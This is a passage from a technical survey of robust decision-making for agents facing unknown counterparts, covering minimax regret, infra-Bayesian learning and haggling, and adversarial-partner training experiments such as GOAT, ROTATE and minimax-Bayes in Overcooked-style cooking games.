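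The largest gap may also lie between the extremes. In one example, a step fails with an unknown probability x, and delay reduces the reward. An agent that gives up after a failure has an expected reward of 1 − x, while one that keeps trying has an expected reward of (1 − x)/(1 − x/4). The two earn the same if the step always works or always fails. The gap is largest, at about 0.07, when x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54, so checking only the corners of the uncertainty set, x = 0 and x = 1, would miss it.

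Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, present a method that works backwards and that they say gives exact minimax regret solutions when uncertainties are independent. If the method covers the environments used in the hardness proof, it must be slow on some of them unless P = NP. Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, describes minimax regret as intractable even when only the rewards are uncertain. With only the rewards uncertain, maximin is still a linear program if a short list of linear conditions defines the possible rewards, because the expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action.

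Engelen and colleagues suggest preparing several policies in advance and choosing between them as evidence comes in. Their example is a device with an unknown amount of slip between 0 and 1. Calibrating it for 1/2 gives a largest possible regret of 1/4. With three calibrations to choose from, this falls to 1/16, and with five to 1/64. These figures hold if the agent picks the best calibration, and they don't include the effort of identifying it.

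### Equilibria with belief sets

A robust Bayesian agent with a fixed belief set only has to solve a linear program to choose its strategy, if the set has few corners. In the strategically robust equilibria described earlier, each player's belief set is centred on what the other players actually do, so the strategies and belief sets have to be computed together. This looks harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, because each set contains infinitely many behaviours and even measuring the distance between two of them requires solving an optimization problem.

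Lanzetti and colleagues show that finding an equilibrium in which each player guards against a worst case is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a somewhat larger game. They use linear-programming duality to replace each player's worst-case search with a few extra variables. The problem is therefore in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution because one lies at the end of a path from a known starting point, though the path may be exponentially long. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game is among the hardest problems in this class.

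A criterion that is no harder to compute than a Nash equilibrium may still be slow to compute. A designer can avoid the slow computation by centring the set on records of past behaviour, because the agent then needs to solve only its own side of the problem.

### Advice that both sides can read

If computing a safe strategy is too hard for an agent, it could ask a more powerful system for help. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) studies what happens if an attacker can get the same advice. In its model, a defender and an attacker play a zero-sum game. The attacker can do every calculation the defender can. Both can solve systems of linear equations, but not necessarily linear programs. An AI without these limits advises them without knowing which of them is asking.

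A theorem from October 2026 shows that if advice always lets the defender compute her maximin strategy, it also always lets the attacker compute his best strategy. The theorem covers generic games, which exclude certain exact ties between payoffs.

The hard part of solving a large game is finding out which actions each side should use. In the proof, the attacker learns this from the defender's strategy. He notes which actions she plays with positive probability and which of his own are best replies. He then chooses probabilities for those replies that give her the same payoff from every action she uses, which only requires solving linear equations.

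We can try this on the zero-sum version of Harsanyi's game, where Top gives the defender 3 or 0 and Bottom gives her 1 or 2. Her maximin strategy gives her the same payoff against both columns, so an attacker who learns it uses both. If he plays Left with probability y, Top gives her 3y and Bottom gives her 2 − y. These are equal at y = 1/2, which is his optimal strategy.

Mattsson and colleagues give a second example, in which the attacker can solve linear programs. The defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets, and her best strategy depends on whether an even split exists, a question that is NP-complete. If the AI gives her a maximin strategy, the attacker can tell from it whether an even split exists. He should attack the first target two thirds of the time if one does and half the time if not.

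The theorem does not weaken the defender's guarantee, because a maximin strategy is safe even against an attacker who knows it. Only people who do not follow the advice are at risk, since they now face a more competent attacker. The theorem covers only fully optimal advice in zero-sum games, so it does not show how much an AI could help the defender by giving slightly worse advice.

### Payoffs and actions the designer must supply

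All of these methods need a complete description of the game, which a designer may not have. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012) considers software that has only a range for the payoffs, for instance because its user cannot state them precisely. It proves that equilibria based on minimax regret still exist in finite games of this kind, but notes that computing minimax regret directly is often infeasible when there are many possible decisions and payoffs.

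Uncertainty about payoffs affects maximin and regret minimization differently. Suppose the payoff for joint cooperation in the Stag Hunt could be anything from 1 to 10. A maximin agent plans for 1 and defects. A regret minimizer almost always cooperates, because it plans for 10, the payoff at which it would most regret defecting. The regret minimizer's behaviour therefore depends on the highest payoff in the range, which may be little more than a guess.

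An agent can estimate missing information from data, but it may need a lot. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study two-player zero-sum games in which the agents must learn how the environment behaves from past records. The amount of data their method needs grows with the number of states times the sum of the two players' numbers of actions. For an earlier method, it grew with the square of the number of states times the product of the numbers of actions. With 100 states and ten actions per player, that factor falls from a million to 2,000. Halving the permitted error still roughly quadruples the amount of data. The method also assumes that the uncertainties are independent.

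More data does not help if the designer has left out one of the counterpart's possible actions. The linear program then lacks a constraint, and the solver will report a guarantee that does not hold. Suppose the counterpart in the Stag Hunt can also rob hare hunters, leaving a defecting agent with −1 and a cooperating agent with 0. A maximin agent unaware of this action defects and expects at least 1/4, but could get −1. If the designer adds the missing action, the maximin agent always cooperates, with a security level of 0, and the regret minimizer cooperates 80% of the time instead of 50%. Using ε-contamination does not fix the omission, because "any behaviour" there means any mixture of the listed actions.

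## Infra-Bayesian agents: theory and first experiments

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents that learn while following the robust Bayesian rule. Vanessa Kosoy developed it with Alex Appel as part of her research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. AXRP (2021), a podcast interview with Kosoy, introduces it as a change to Bayesian decision theory for agents whose real environment may not be among those they can consider.

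### When the truth is not on the list

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic description of its environment. It gives each one a prior probability and shifts weight towards those that predict well. If the true description is on the list, a condition known as realizability or having a grain of truth, the learner's forecasts eventually match what happens.

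Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example of how a Bayesian learner can fail when its assumptions are wrong. The learner assumes that it is seeing tosses of a single coin with an unknown bias. In fact the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After n tosses with h heads, the learner gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). After seven tosses it gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the next eight tosses are tails. After fifteen it gives tails a probability of about 65%, and the next sixteen are heads. More data does not help, because the learner makes the same mistake at every switch and takes longer each time to correct it.

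Realizability is especially hard to achieve when the environment contains other agents. An agent cannot contain a complete model of something more complex than itself, and two agents of equal complexity cannot each contain a perfect model of the other. *Fixed points in mortal population games* mentions a related result by John Nachbar. Loosely, if the set of possible strategies is rich enough, two players cannot both predict each other correctly and both play best replies to their predictions.

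Gelb also describes a bet that exploits this weakness. There are two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. An agent called Omega picks one question and offers a bet on it that pays $1.10 for a right answer and costs $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes he has an even chance of being right, so he expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But Omega can predict both the truth and Bob's answers, and it picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only when he would be right about both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average.

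Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses the question. Her belief set contains a distribution for every way the choice could depend on the answers. Whatever she plans to answer, she would lose on average under some distribution in the set, so she declines the bet.

Declining is her best option only if Omega can foresee her answers. If she could answer by tossing a coin that Omega cannot predict, she would be right half the time on either question and gain an average of 5 cents per bet.

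### Partial hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, as "every other digit is 0" does. Formally, such a hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit the description, and the agent treats it as a belief set.

The agent can consider many such hypotheses at once and give them ordinary prior probabilities. It values a plan at Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ, where wᵢ is the prior probability of hypothesis i and mᵢ is the plan's worst expected payoff under it. The agent therefore assumes the worst within each hypothesis, then averages across them. ε-contamination is a simple case with two hypotheses, one that the forecast is right and one that anything may happen.

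### Updating a belief set

Learning with a set of distributions takes more than updating each one by Bayes' rule. Suppose one distribution gave an observation a probability of 50% and another gave it 1%. If the agent updates both and still treats them as fully possible, it ignores that the first gave the observation fifty times as much probability.

Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), solve this by attaching two numbers to each distribution. An affine measure, or a-measure, is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale and b is an offset. If f is the payoff from each possible course of events, the a-measure values it at

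λ𝔼_μ[f] + b.

A belief state is a set of a-measures, each consisting of a probability distribution scaled by a factor λ, plus a constant b. The belief state's lower expectation is the smallest value any of them gives. At the start, every λ is 1 and every b is 0, so taking this minimum is the ordinary robust Bayesian rule. After an observation, each a-measure keeps only the part of its distribution consistent with what was observed, so distributions that gave the observation a low probability shrink more. The payoff the agent expected in the excluded cases is added to b.

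Their example shows why the offset is needed. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two possible environments and has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side shown and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

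Saying "tails" when the coin shows tails is clearly right, since it helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. That leaves two plans to compare, if the agent does not randomize:

| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent plans to say "tails" every time. Suppose the coin shows heads. Heads has probability 1/2 in both environments, so Bayes' rule does not favour either. The payoff for saying "heads" is 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while the payoff for saying "tails" is 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst-case payoff of 0, so an agent that forgets the case where the coin shows tails no longer has a reason to keep to its plan.

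With offsets, the agent also counts what it would have earned on tails, which is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is then worth 1/2 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. These values match the table, so the agent still says "tails". A final step rescales all the values without changing their order.

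The same method works for the earlier variation on the Stag Hunt, where a maximin agent planned to cooperate if a coin landed heads but defected when it did. If an agent still counts the side payment it would have received on tails, its worst-case value is 1/2 for cooperating and 3/8 for defecting, so it cooperates as planned.

An agent that has seen heads still takes the tails branch into account because the guarantee covers the whole plan, as judged before the toss. If the environment is COPY, the agent gets nothing for saying "tails" after seeing heads, and the payoff that was supposed to make up for this belongs to a branch that did not happen. A designer who wants a new guarantee after each observation would therefore not be satisfied. The offsets also depend on the agent's payoffs and on what it would have done in the other branch, so its beliefs are no longer separate from its goals.

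### Learning to earn the best guarantee

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove that an agent can learn something useful in a fairly general setting, which consistent updating alone does not guarantee. In each round the agent chooses an action, observes an outcome and receives a payoff between 0 and 1. A hypothesis M assigns each action a set of possible outcome distributions. The environment may pick any distribution from the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.

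Let v(M) be the highest expected payoff per round that the agent could guarantee itself if it knew that M was true. Its regret against M over T rounds is

T·v(M) − (its expected total payoff),

in the worst environment that fits M. The benchmark is a security level. Appel and Kosoy avoid external regret because, for some environments of this kind, it must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

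A low-regret agent can still do well against a friendly counterpart, because several hypotheses can be true at once. In the Stag Hunt, an agent might have the hypotheses "the counterpart may do anything" and "the counterpart cooperates at least 90% of the time, whatever has happened before". The first has a value of 1/4 and the second 0.9. If the counterpart is that cooperative, both hypotheses are true, and an agent with low regret against both must average close to 0.9 in the long run. If the counterpart always defects, only the first is true, and the agent needs to average only about 1/4.

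This depends on having a suitable hypothesis on the list. Tit-for-tat might make any move in a given round, depending on the agent's last move, so the only true hypothesis about single rounds is the uninformative one. The agent can instead plan ten rounds at a time and consider the hypothesis that its counterpart copies its previous move within each block. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating nine times and then defecting guarantees 7 points per block even if the counterpart starts by defecting. That is 0.7 per round, compared with a security level of 0.25.

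Appel and Kosoy's regret bound depends mainly on the decision-estimation coefficient and the quality of the agent's forecasts. The coefficient measures how much payoff the agent may have to give up while it cannot tell the remaining hypotheses apart. The forecasting method works like a prediction market with a bettor for each hypothesis. If a hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts keep violating it, its bettor makes money. Another bettor profits when the forecasts predict too much reward. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can therefore profit forever, so the forecasts cannot stay badly wrong or keep overestimating reward.

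With N hypotheses, the total forecasting error stays below ln(2N/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the game lasts. For δ = 0.01, going from a thousand hypotheses to a million raises this limit from about 12 to 19, so a long list of hypotheses doesn't require much more data.

For environments with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the new bound on regret over T episodes grows roughly as H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), so the new one is better in the long run. After adjusting for a difference in how the two results scale payoffs, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only once T exceeds about S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time one could achieve similar regret.

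These bounds are weaker than a payoff floor that holds from the first round, because the agent can fall below its security level while it tests optimistic hypotheses. Its average shortfall per round tends to zero, but the bounds allow the total shortfall to keep growing, which the ledger used in poker does not.

### Haggling

When two such agents meet, a guarantee of the security level does not say whether they will cooperate, since two permanent defectors also receive it. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024), which develops an idea of Kosoy's, gives an informal argument that a certain kind of infra-Bayesian learner will usually find something better in repeated two-player games. Each agent

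1. lists the hypotheses that fit the play so far,
2. keeps those that promise it the highest guaranteed payoff,
3. picks one of these at random, in proportion to its prior probability, and
4. plays the best strategy for that hypothesis until the other player does something the hypothesis rules out, then starts again.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent starts by hoping that the other will cooperate while it defects. Both immediately turn out to be wrong. They then try slightly less ambitious hypotheses, gradually lowering their demands like two people haggling over a price. If they do so at a similar rate, both will eventually be trying hypotheses under which they are guaranteed the payoff from mutual cooperation.

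The two agents still have to start cooperating at the same time. The argument relies on "password" hypotheses, under which the other player will cooperate after the agent plays a certain sequence of actions, and will continue for as long as the agent does. With enough passwords of different lengths, the two agents will probably finish playing a password at the same time. From then on, each sees the cooperation its hypothesis predicted, so neither has a reason to stop cooperating.

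An agent that lowers its demands much faster than the other may settle for its security level, in which case the most likely result is mutual defection. The conjecture is that two players end up either near a Pareto-optimal outcome, where neither could gain without the other losing, or with one player at its security level and the other playing a best reply.

The assumptions are strong. Both agents must use this algorithm, with a finite list of hypotheses that specify which actions are possible but contain no probabilities. Every hypothesis must also let the agent return to its starting point, which rules out the permanent retaliation that makes low policy regret impossible. Under these assumptions, a patient agent provably earns at least the value of any true hypothesis on its list. The list always includes "anything may happen", so the agent is safe in the long run, but only at the payoff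 it could guarantee with a single action. In Harsanyi's game that payoff is 1, although randomizing would guarantee 3/2. Nobody has proved the claim about cooperation. In a later review posted with *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, Kosoy writes that there is not yet even a rigorous conjecture.

With three players, haggling can lead to an outcome that is worse for everyone than another available one. In one example, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if the requests are 3, 3 and 1, or 1, 1 and 3. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets nothing. With any other combination, everyone gets nothing. All three start at 3, and if they lower their requests at a similar rate, Alice and Bob settle on 2, although all three would have got more with 3, 3 and 1.

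### The first working agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). The agent stores only the corners of its belief set and updates them one by one. When the set has a single member, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent, and the two produced the same results in tests with matching random seeds.

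The tests use bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between "arms" that pay out at unknown rates. In one test, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain that both probabilities are at particular ends of their ranges. Some of these agents pull the first arm and risk a larger regret. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, so this test shows little advantage for the new method.

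Under minimax regret, the best policy is instead to pull the second arm 62.5% of the time. This lowers the largest regret per round to about 0.19, compared with 0.3 for pulling it every time, which occurs when the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. It also lowers the guaranteed payoff from 0.4 to about 0.36.

The "trap bandit" is more informative. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a dangerous world, the better-paying arm is a trap that occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm pays better but not to whether the world is dangerous. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the arm with the higher expected payoff. Regret is measured against an agent that knows the true world.

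| Dangerous worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The numbers fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trap. Pulling the trap yields 9.6 less on average than pulling the other arm, which implies that the infra-Bayesian agent pulled it just once in its median run in the dangerous setting. The Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled the trap about 63 times in its median run. In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

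When danger was common, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior, without needing that prior. When danger was rare, it earned less than half of what it could have because it was too cautious. The median and the 95th percentile cannot show what happens in the 1% of worlds that are dangerous, but counting those worlds would still leave the infra-Bayesian agent behind. Even if the Bayesian pulled the trap every time in them, its average regret would rise by only 9.6.

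The prior that did so badly was also extreme. Once an agent knows which arm has the higher payoff, that arm is worth 0.7 − 10α per pull if the world is dangerous with probability α, and the other is worth 0.3, so the two are equal at α = 4%. A Bayesian who thought danger even 10% likely would have avoided the trap fairly reliably. A robust Bayesian whose belief set contained only probabilities of danger up to 3% would have pulled the better arm. Much of the payoff lost in safe worlds therefore comes from including certainty of danger in the belief set.

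Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor guesses the agent's choice. The agent can take a closed box, or take both that box and another containing $1. The closed box contains $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box yields 10α on average and taking both yields 10(1 − α) + 1, so one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tested planning.

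The program handles only small problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state, so it cannot yet play the repeated games above. Aryal and colleagues also note that its regret grows linearly with time. This is consistent with the slower growth in Appel and Kosoy's work, because the benchmarks differ. An agent that keeps pulling the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 per round compared with someone who knows the world is safe, but loses nothing compared with the best guarantee for a belief set that includes danger. If "safe" and "dangerous" were separate hypotheses, the agent would have to test the trap to achieve low regret against both, so a designer who cannot accept a single catastrophe might prefer the linear regret.

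### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The obvious objection is that something terrible is always possible, so an agent that plans for the worst will achieve very little. Diffractor and Vanessa point out that an agent without a real adversary will do better than its guarantee. This is true, but the 99 pulls of the worse arm show that it does not fully answer the objection.

An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to assume the worst about everything. Suppose it gives a 5% weight to the hypothesis that a disaster will reduce its payoff to 0 whatever it does. This lowers the value of every plan by the same proportion, so the agent makes the same choice as it would without the hypothesis. If the designer instead puts the disaster and normal conditions into one set without weights, the disaster is the worst case for every plan, so every plan is worth 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer a good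 one.

The theory therefore leaves the designer to decide which uncertainties get probabilities. It also relaxes the realizability condition without removing it. The hypothesis "anything may happen" is always true but guarantees only the security level, and to guarantee more the agent needs a true hypothesis that is also informative. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) called the general guarantees available at the time "pretty weak". Appel and Kosoy's later bounds are an improvement, but their practical value depends on whether someone can write partial descriptions of strangers' software that are both true and useful.

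## Training experiments: worst-case payoff against worst-case regret

A designer can't list every way a stranger's software might behave, so they may prefer to train a neural network with many partners and hope that it copes with new ones. To choose these partners, the designer can train an adversary, a second network that searches for partners with which the agent does badly, as measured by either low payoff or high regret. Several research groups have trained agents using each measure and then tested them with new partners.

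### Cooking with strangers

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of cooperating with unfamiliar partners without agreeing on anything beforehand. Agents that train only with copies of themselves tend to do this badly, because they settle on arbitrary habits that unfamiliar partners do not share.

Researchers often run these tests in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks work in a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They carry ingredients to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. In one kitchen, the cooks can either pass onions across a central counter or carry them around it, so an agent that waits at the counter wastes time if its partner prefers to carry them around.

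Both cooks receive the same score, so a partner can lower the agent's payoff only by lowering its own. An adversary rewarded for lowering the agent's payoff therefore learns to sabotage the team. For example, if neither cook can make soup alone, the partner can stand still in a corner. The agent then scores 0 whatever it does, so it learns nothing because its scores don't show which actions were better.

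The agent's regret is also 0, because no other agent could have scored more. An adversary rewarded for raising regret therefore has to find a partner with whom a better agent would have succeeded. For example, if the best reply to some partner scores 120 and the agent scores 20, the agent's regret is 100, which is how much it could improve with that partner.

Training teammates to maximize regret instead of minimizing payoff does not entirely remove their incentive to sabotage. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the agent chooses A or B and its teammate chooses X or Y. If the teammate chooses X, both get 5 whatever the agent does. If it chooses Y, both get 1 when the agent chooses A and 0 when the agent chooses B. If the agent chooses B with probability b, its regret is 0 against X and b against Y. Whenever b is above 0, a teammate that maximizes regret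 therefore chooses Y, which also minimizes the payoff.

### GOAT: a limited choice of partners

One remedy is to restrict the partners that the adversary can create. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, call their method GOAT. They first train a generative model on 100,000 games between simulated cooks that cooperate. The model turns a list of 16 numbers into a cook with particular habits. They then freeze the model and repeat four steps:

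1. The adversary picks the 16 numbers.
2. The resulting cook plays one game with a copy of itself and one with the agent.
3. The adversary's reward is the first score minus the second.
4. The agent adjusts its strategy to raise its own score.

The difference in step 3 is only a stand-in for regret, because a cook's copy may not be its best partner. Two copies of a cook that only delivers dishes would score nothing together, so the adversary would have no reason to choose that cook, even though an agent could learn to cook for it.

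Chaudhary and colleagues compared the two objectives in a kitchen where the cooks can make tomato or onion soup. They trained a second agent with the same frozen model, but rewarded its adversary for low scores. The agent trained on regret scored higher when paired with a program that imitates human players. The payoff adversary had spent most of its training choosing from one group of unproductive cooks, including one that stood still in a corner, so training the model only on cooperative games had not prevented it from producing useless partners. The regret adversary kept moving to different kinds of cook, presumably because the agent had adapted to the earlier ones.

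They also recruited 40 people to play with six agents. In the tomato-and-onion kitchen, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method, which draws partners at random from a generative model. In a simpler kitchen the two did not differ significantly, probably because both were close to the maximum score. One of the significance tests gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which 40 independent players could hardly produce, so the tests probably overstate the certainty. The six agents did not include the one trained on low scores, so the 38% measures the benefit of searching for difficult partners over sampling them at random, and is little evidence on whether the search should use regret or payoff.

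### ROTATE: partners that must stay competent

In ROTATE, each teammate is a new network, which gives the adversary more freedom. Wang and colleagues define cooperative regret as the team's score when the teammate plays with its best possible partner, minus the team's score when the teammate plays with the agent. ROTATE trains a teammate to raise this regret, adds the teammate to a collection, trains the agent with the whole collection, and repeats.

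A teammate can produce high regret by working well with a partner that plays the best reply to it and sabotaging everyone else. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot chef that cooks competently but shuts down for the rest of the game if its partner comes too close. The best reply is to keep a distance, which scores well. An agent that comes too close scores nothing more, whatever it does next.

ROTATE therefore measures regret from situations throughout the game, including those that the agent has reached with the teammate. It also rewards the teammate for the score that a best reply could achieve from those situations. Once the robot has shut down, even a best reply scores nothing, so shutting down is no longer advantageous. The same reward fixes the problem in the example with X and Y. If the best reply's payoff has weight λ, X is worth 5λ to the teammate and Y is worth b + λ, so any λ above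 1/4 makes the teammate choose X.

Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-round game that either player can end early, with a loss of 1 for each. When they rewarded teammates only for regret measured from the start of the game, the last teammate was almost certain to end the game in over a third of the possible situations. With ROTATE's objective, the last teammate almost never ended it.

The next experiment compared ROTATE with six other methods on five kitchens and a foraging game, using 9 to 13 unfamiliar teammates for each task. Two of the six are Minimax Return, which uses an adversary rewarded for low payoffs, and PAIRED, which uses regret measured from the start of the game. The table gives average scores, which for the foraging game are the percentage of food eaten. The last two columns show the score with the worst teammate as a fraction of the estimated best reply's score.

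| Task | ROTATE | PAIRED | Minimax Return | ROTATE, worst teammate | Minimax Return, worst teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5 | 63.8 | 19.0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 85.8 | 107.9 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 186.2 | 258.6 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 75.3 | 64.6 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 101.6 | 77.9 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
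| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 50.5 | 36.3 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

The agent trained for the worst-case payoff had a lower worst-case result than ROTATE on five of the six tasks. Its training had prepared it for saboteurs, but Wang and colleagues tested it with teammates that a suitable partner could work with. They do describe some of these teammates as somewhat adversarial.

The exception is Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen in which each cook can make soup alone. A saboteur there cannot stop the agent from scoring, and learning to work alone also helps the agent with ordinary partners. In Forced Coordination, where the cooks need each other, the same training did worse than every other method.

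Training on regret does not always give better results, since PAIRED did worse than Minimax Return in two kitchens. Wang and colleagues suggest that PAIRED is held back by measuring regret only from the start and by training all its networks in lockstep. Results also depend on the weight given to competence. In Counter Circuit, a moderate weight worked best with unfamiliar partners, because the agent learned less from teammates that were too easy to work with.

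### Searching for the worst mix of partners

Another approach keeps a fixed list of partners and searches for the probability distribution over them that is worst for the agent. This approach, known as minimax-Bayes, comes from statistics, where that distribution is called the least favourable prior. The agent in effect plays a game against Nature, in which the agent chooses a strategy, Nature chooses the prior, and neither sees the other's choice. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error in an unknown environment. If the list of environments is finite, von Neumann's theorem applies, and the solution has the best possible worst case over that list.

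In the Stag Hunt, the least favourable prior for payoff is certainty of meeting a defector, while for regret it is even odds of meeting a cooperator or a defector. Under even odds, always cooperating does as well on average as the coin toss that minimizes worst-case regret, but its largest regret is twice as high. Knowing the worst prior is therefore not enough to find the right strategy, as Kleine Buening and colleagues emphasize. Their main algorithm adjusts the prior and the strategy together in small steps.

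The experiments minimized regret because a Nature that minimizes payoff could choose environments with no rewards. The resulting strategies were more robust than those trained on a uniform prior, which treats all environments as equally likely.

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) applies the method to partners and tests both objectives. As the agent trains, the algorithm shifts weight towards partners with whom the agent has a low payoff or a high regret, depending on the objective. The experiments use two kitchens and a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round of the Dilemma, a player gets 4 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection, 5 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The table shows results with partners not used in training. The last three rows use partners from Melting Pot, a standard set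 of multi-agent tests.

| Test | Training | Average payoff | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Worst-case payoff | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Worst-case regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Uniform | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Cooking, new partners | Worst-case payoff | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Cooking, new partners | Worst-case regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
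| Cooking, new partners | Uniform | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Cooking, Melting Pot | Worst-case payoff | 273.8 | 224.9 | 118.0 |
| Cooking, Melting Pot | Worst-case regret | 206.8 | 148.7 | 187.1 |
| Cooking, Melting Pot | Uniform | 171.8 | 106.3 | 228.1 |

In the kitchens, both objectives beat uniform training on every measure, and worst-case payoff did best overall. With the Melting Pot partners, training on worst-case payoff even led to lower regret than training on regret did. Villin and colleagues suggest that this happened because their estimates of the best replies were too rough. Each estimate took ten million steps of training, so the estimates for all ten training partners took about 100 million steps, compared with 40 million for the agent itself.

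The payoff objective probably did better here than in the other two studies because the adversary could only change how often the agent met each of ten partners. All ten had learned to cook for a reward, so the adversary could not create a saboteur. Villin and colleagues also made the program pick a partner at random 5% of the time, so the agent kept meeting all ten.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, training with a fixed list of partners was not enough. The partner that gives the agent the lowest payoff always defects, so training concentrated on that partner and the agent rarely played with cooperators. It learned to defect but not how to respond to cooperation. Its largest regret, 9, matches the shortfall when it plays a copy of itself and each gets 3 instead of 12.

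Villin and colleagues note that another strategy could have the same worst-case payoff and less regret. Suppose the agent defects in the first round and its partner cooperates. The agent then has 5 points, already more than the 3 it can guarantee over the whole game, so it could safely cooperate in both remaining rounds. The payoff objective does not reward learning this, because the agent's worst case would be the same.

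Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for partners outside the training list. If each new partner's action probabilities differ from those of some training partner by less than ε in total, the agent's worst-case payoff falls by at most εT²M/2, where T is the number of rounds and M is the largest payoff in a round. With their values for the Prisoner's Dilemma (ε = 0.5, T = 3 and M = 5), the bound allows a fall of 11.25. This is more than the guaranteed payoff of 3, so the bound adds nothing to the fact that payoffs cannot be negative. In the kitchens, the networks only approximately solve the training problem, so the worst payoff in the table was measured with particular partners and is not a proven lower bound.

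### Equal tuning and imperfect best replies

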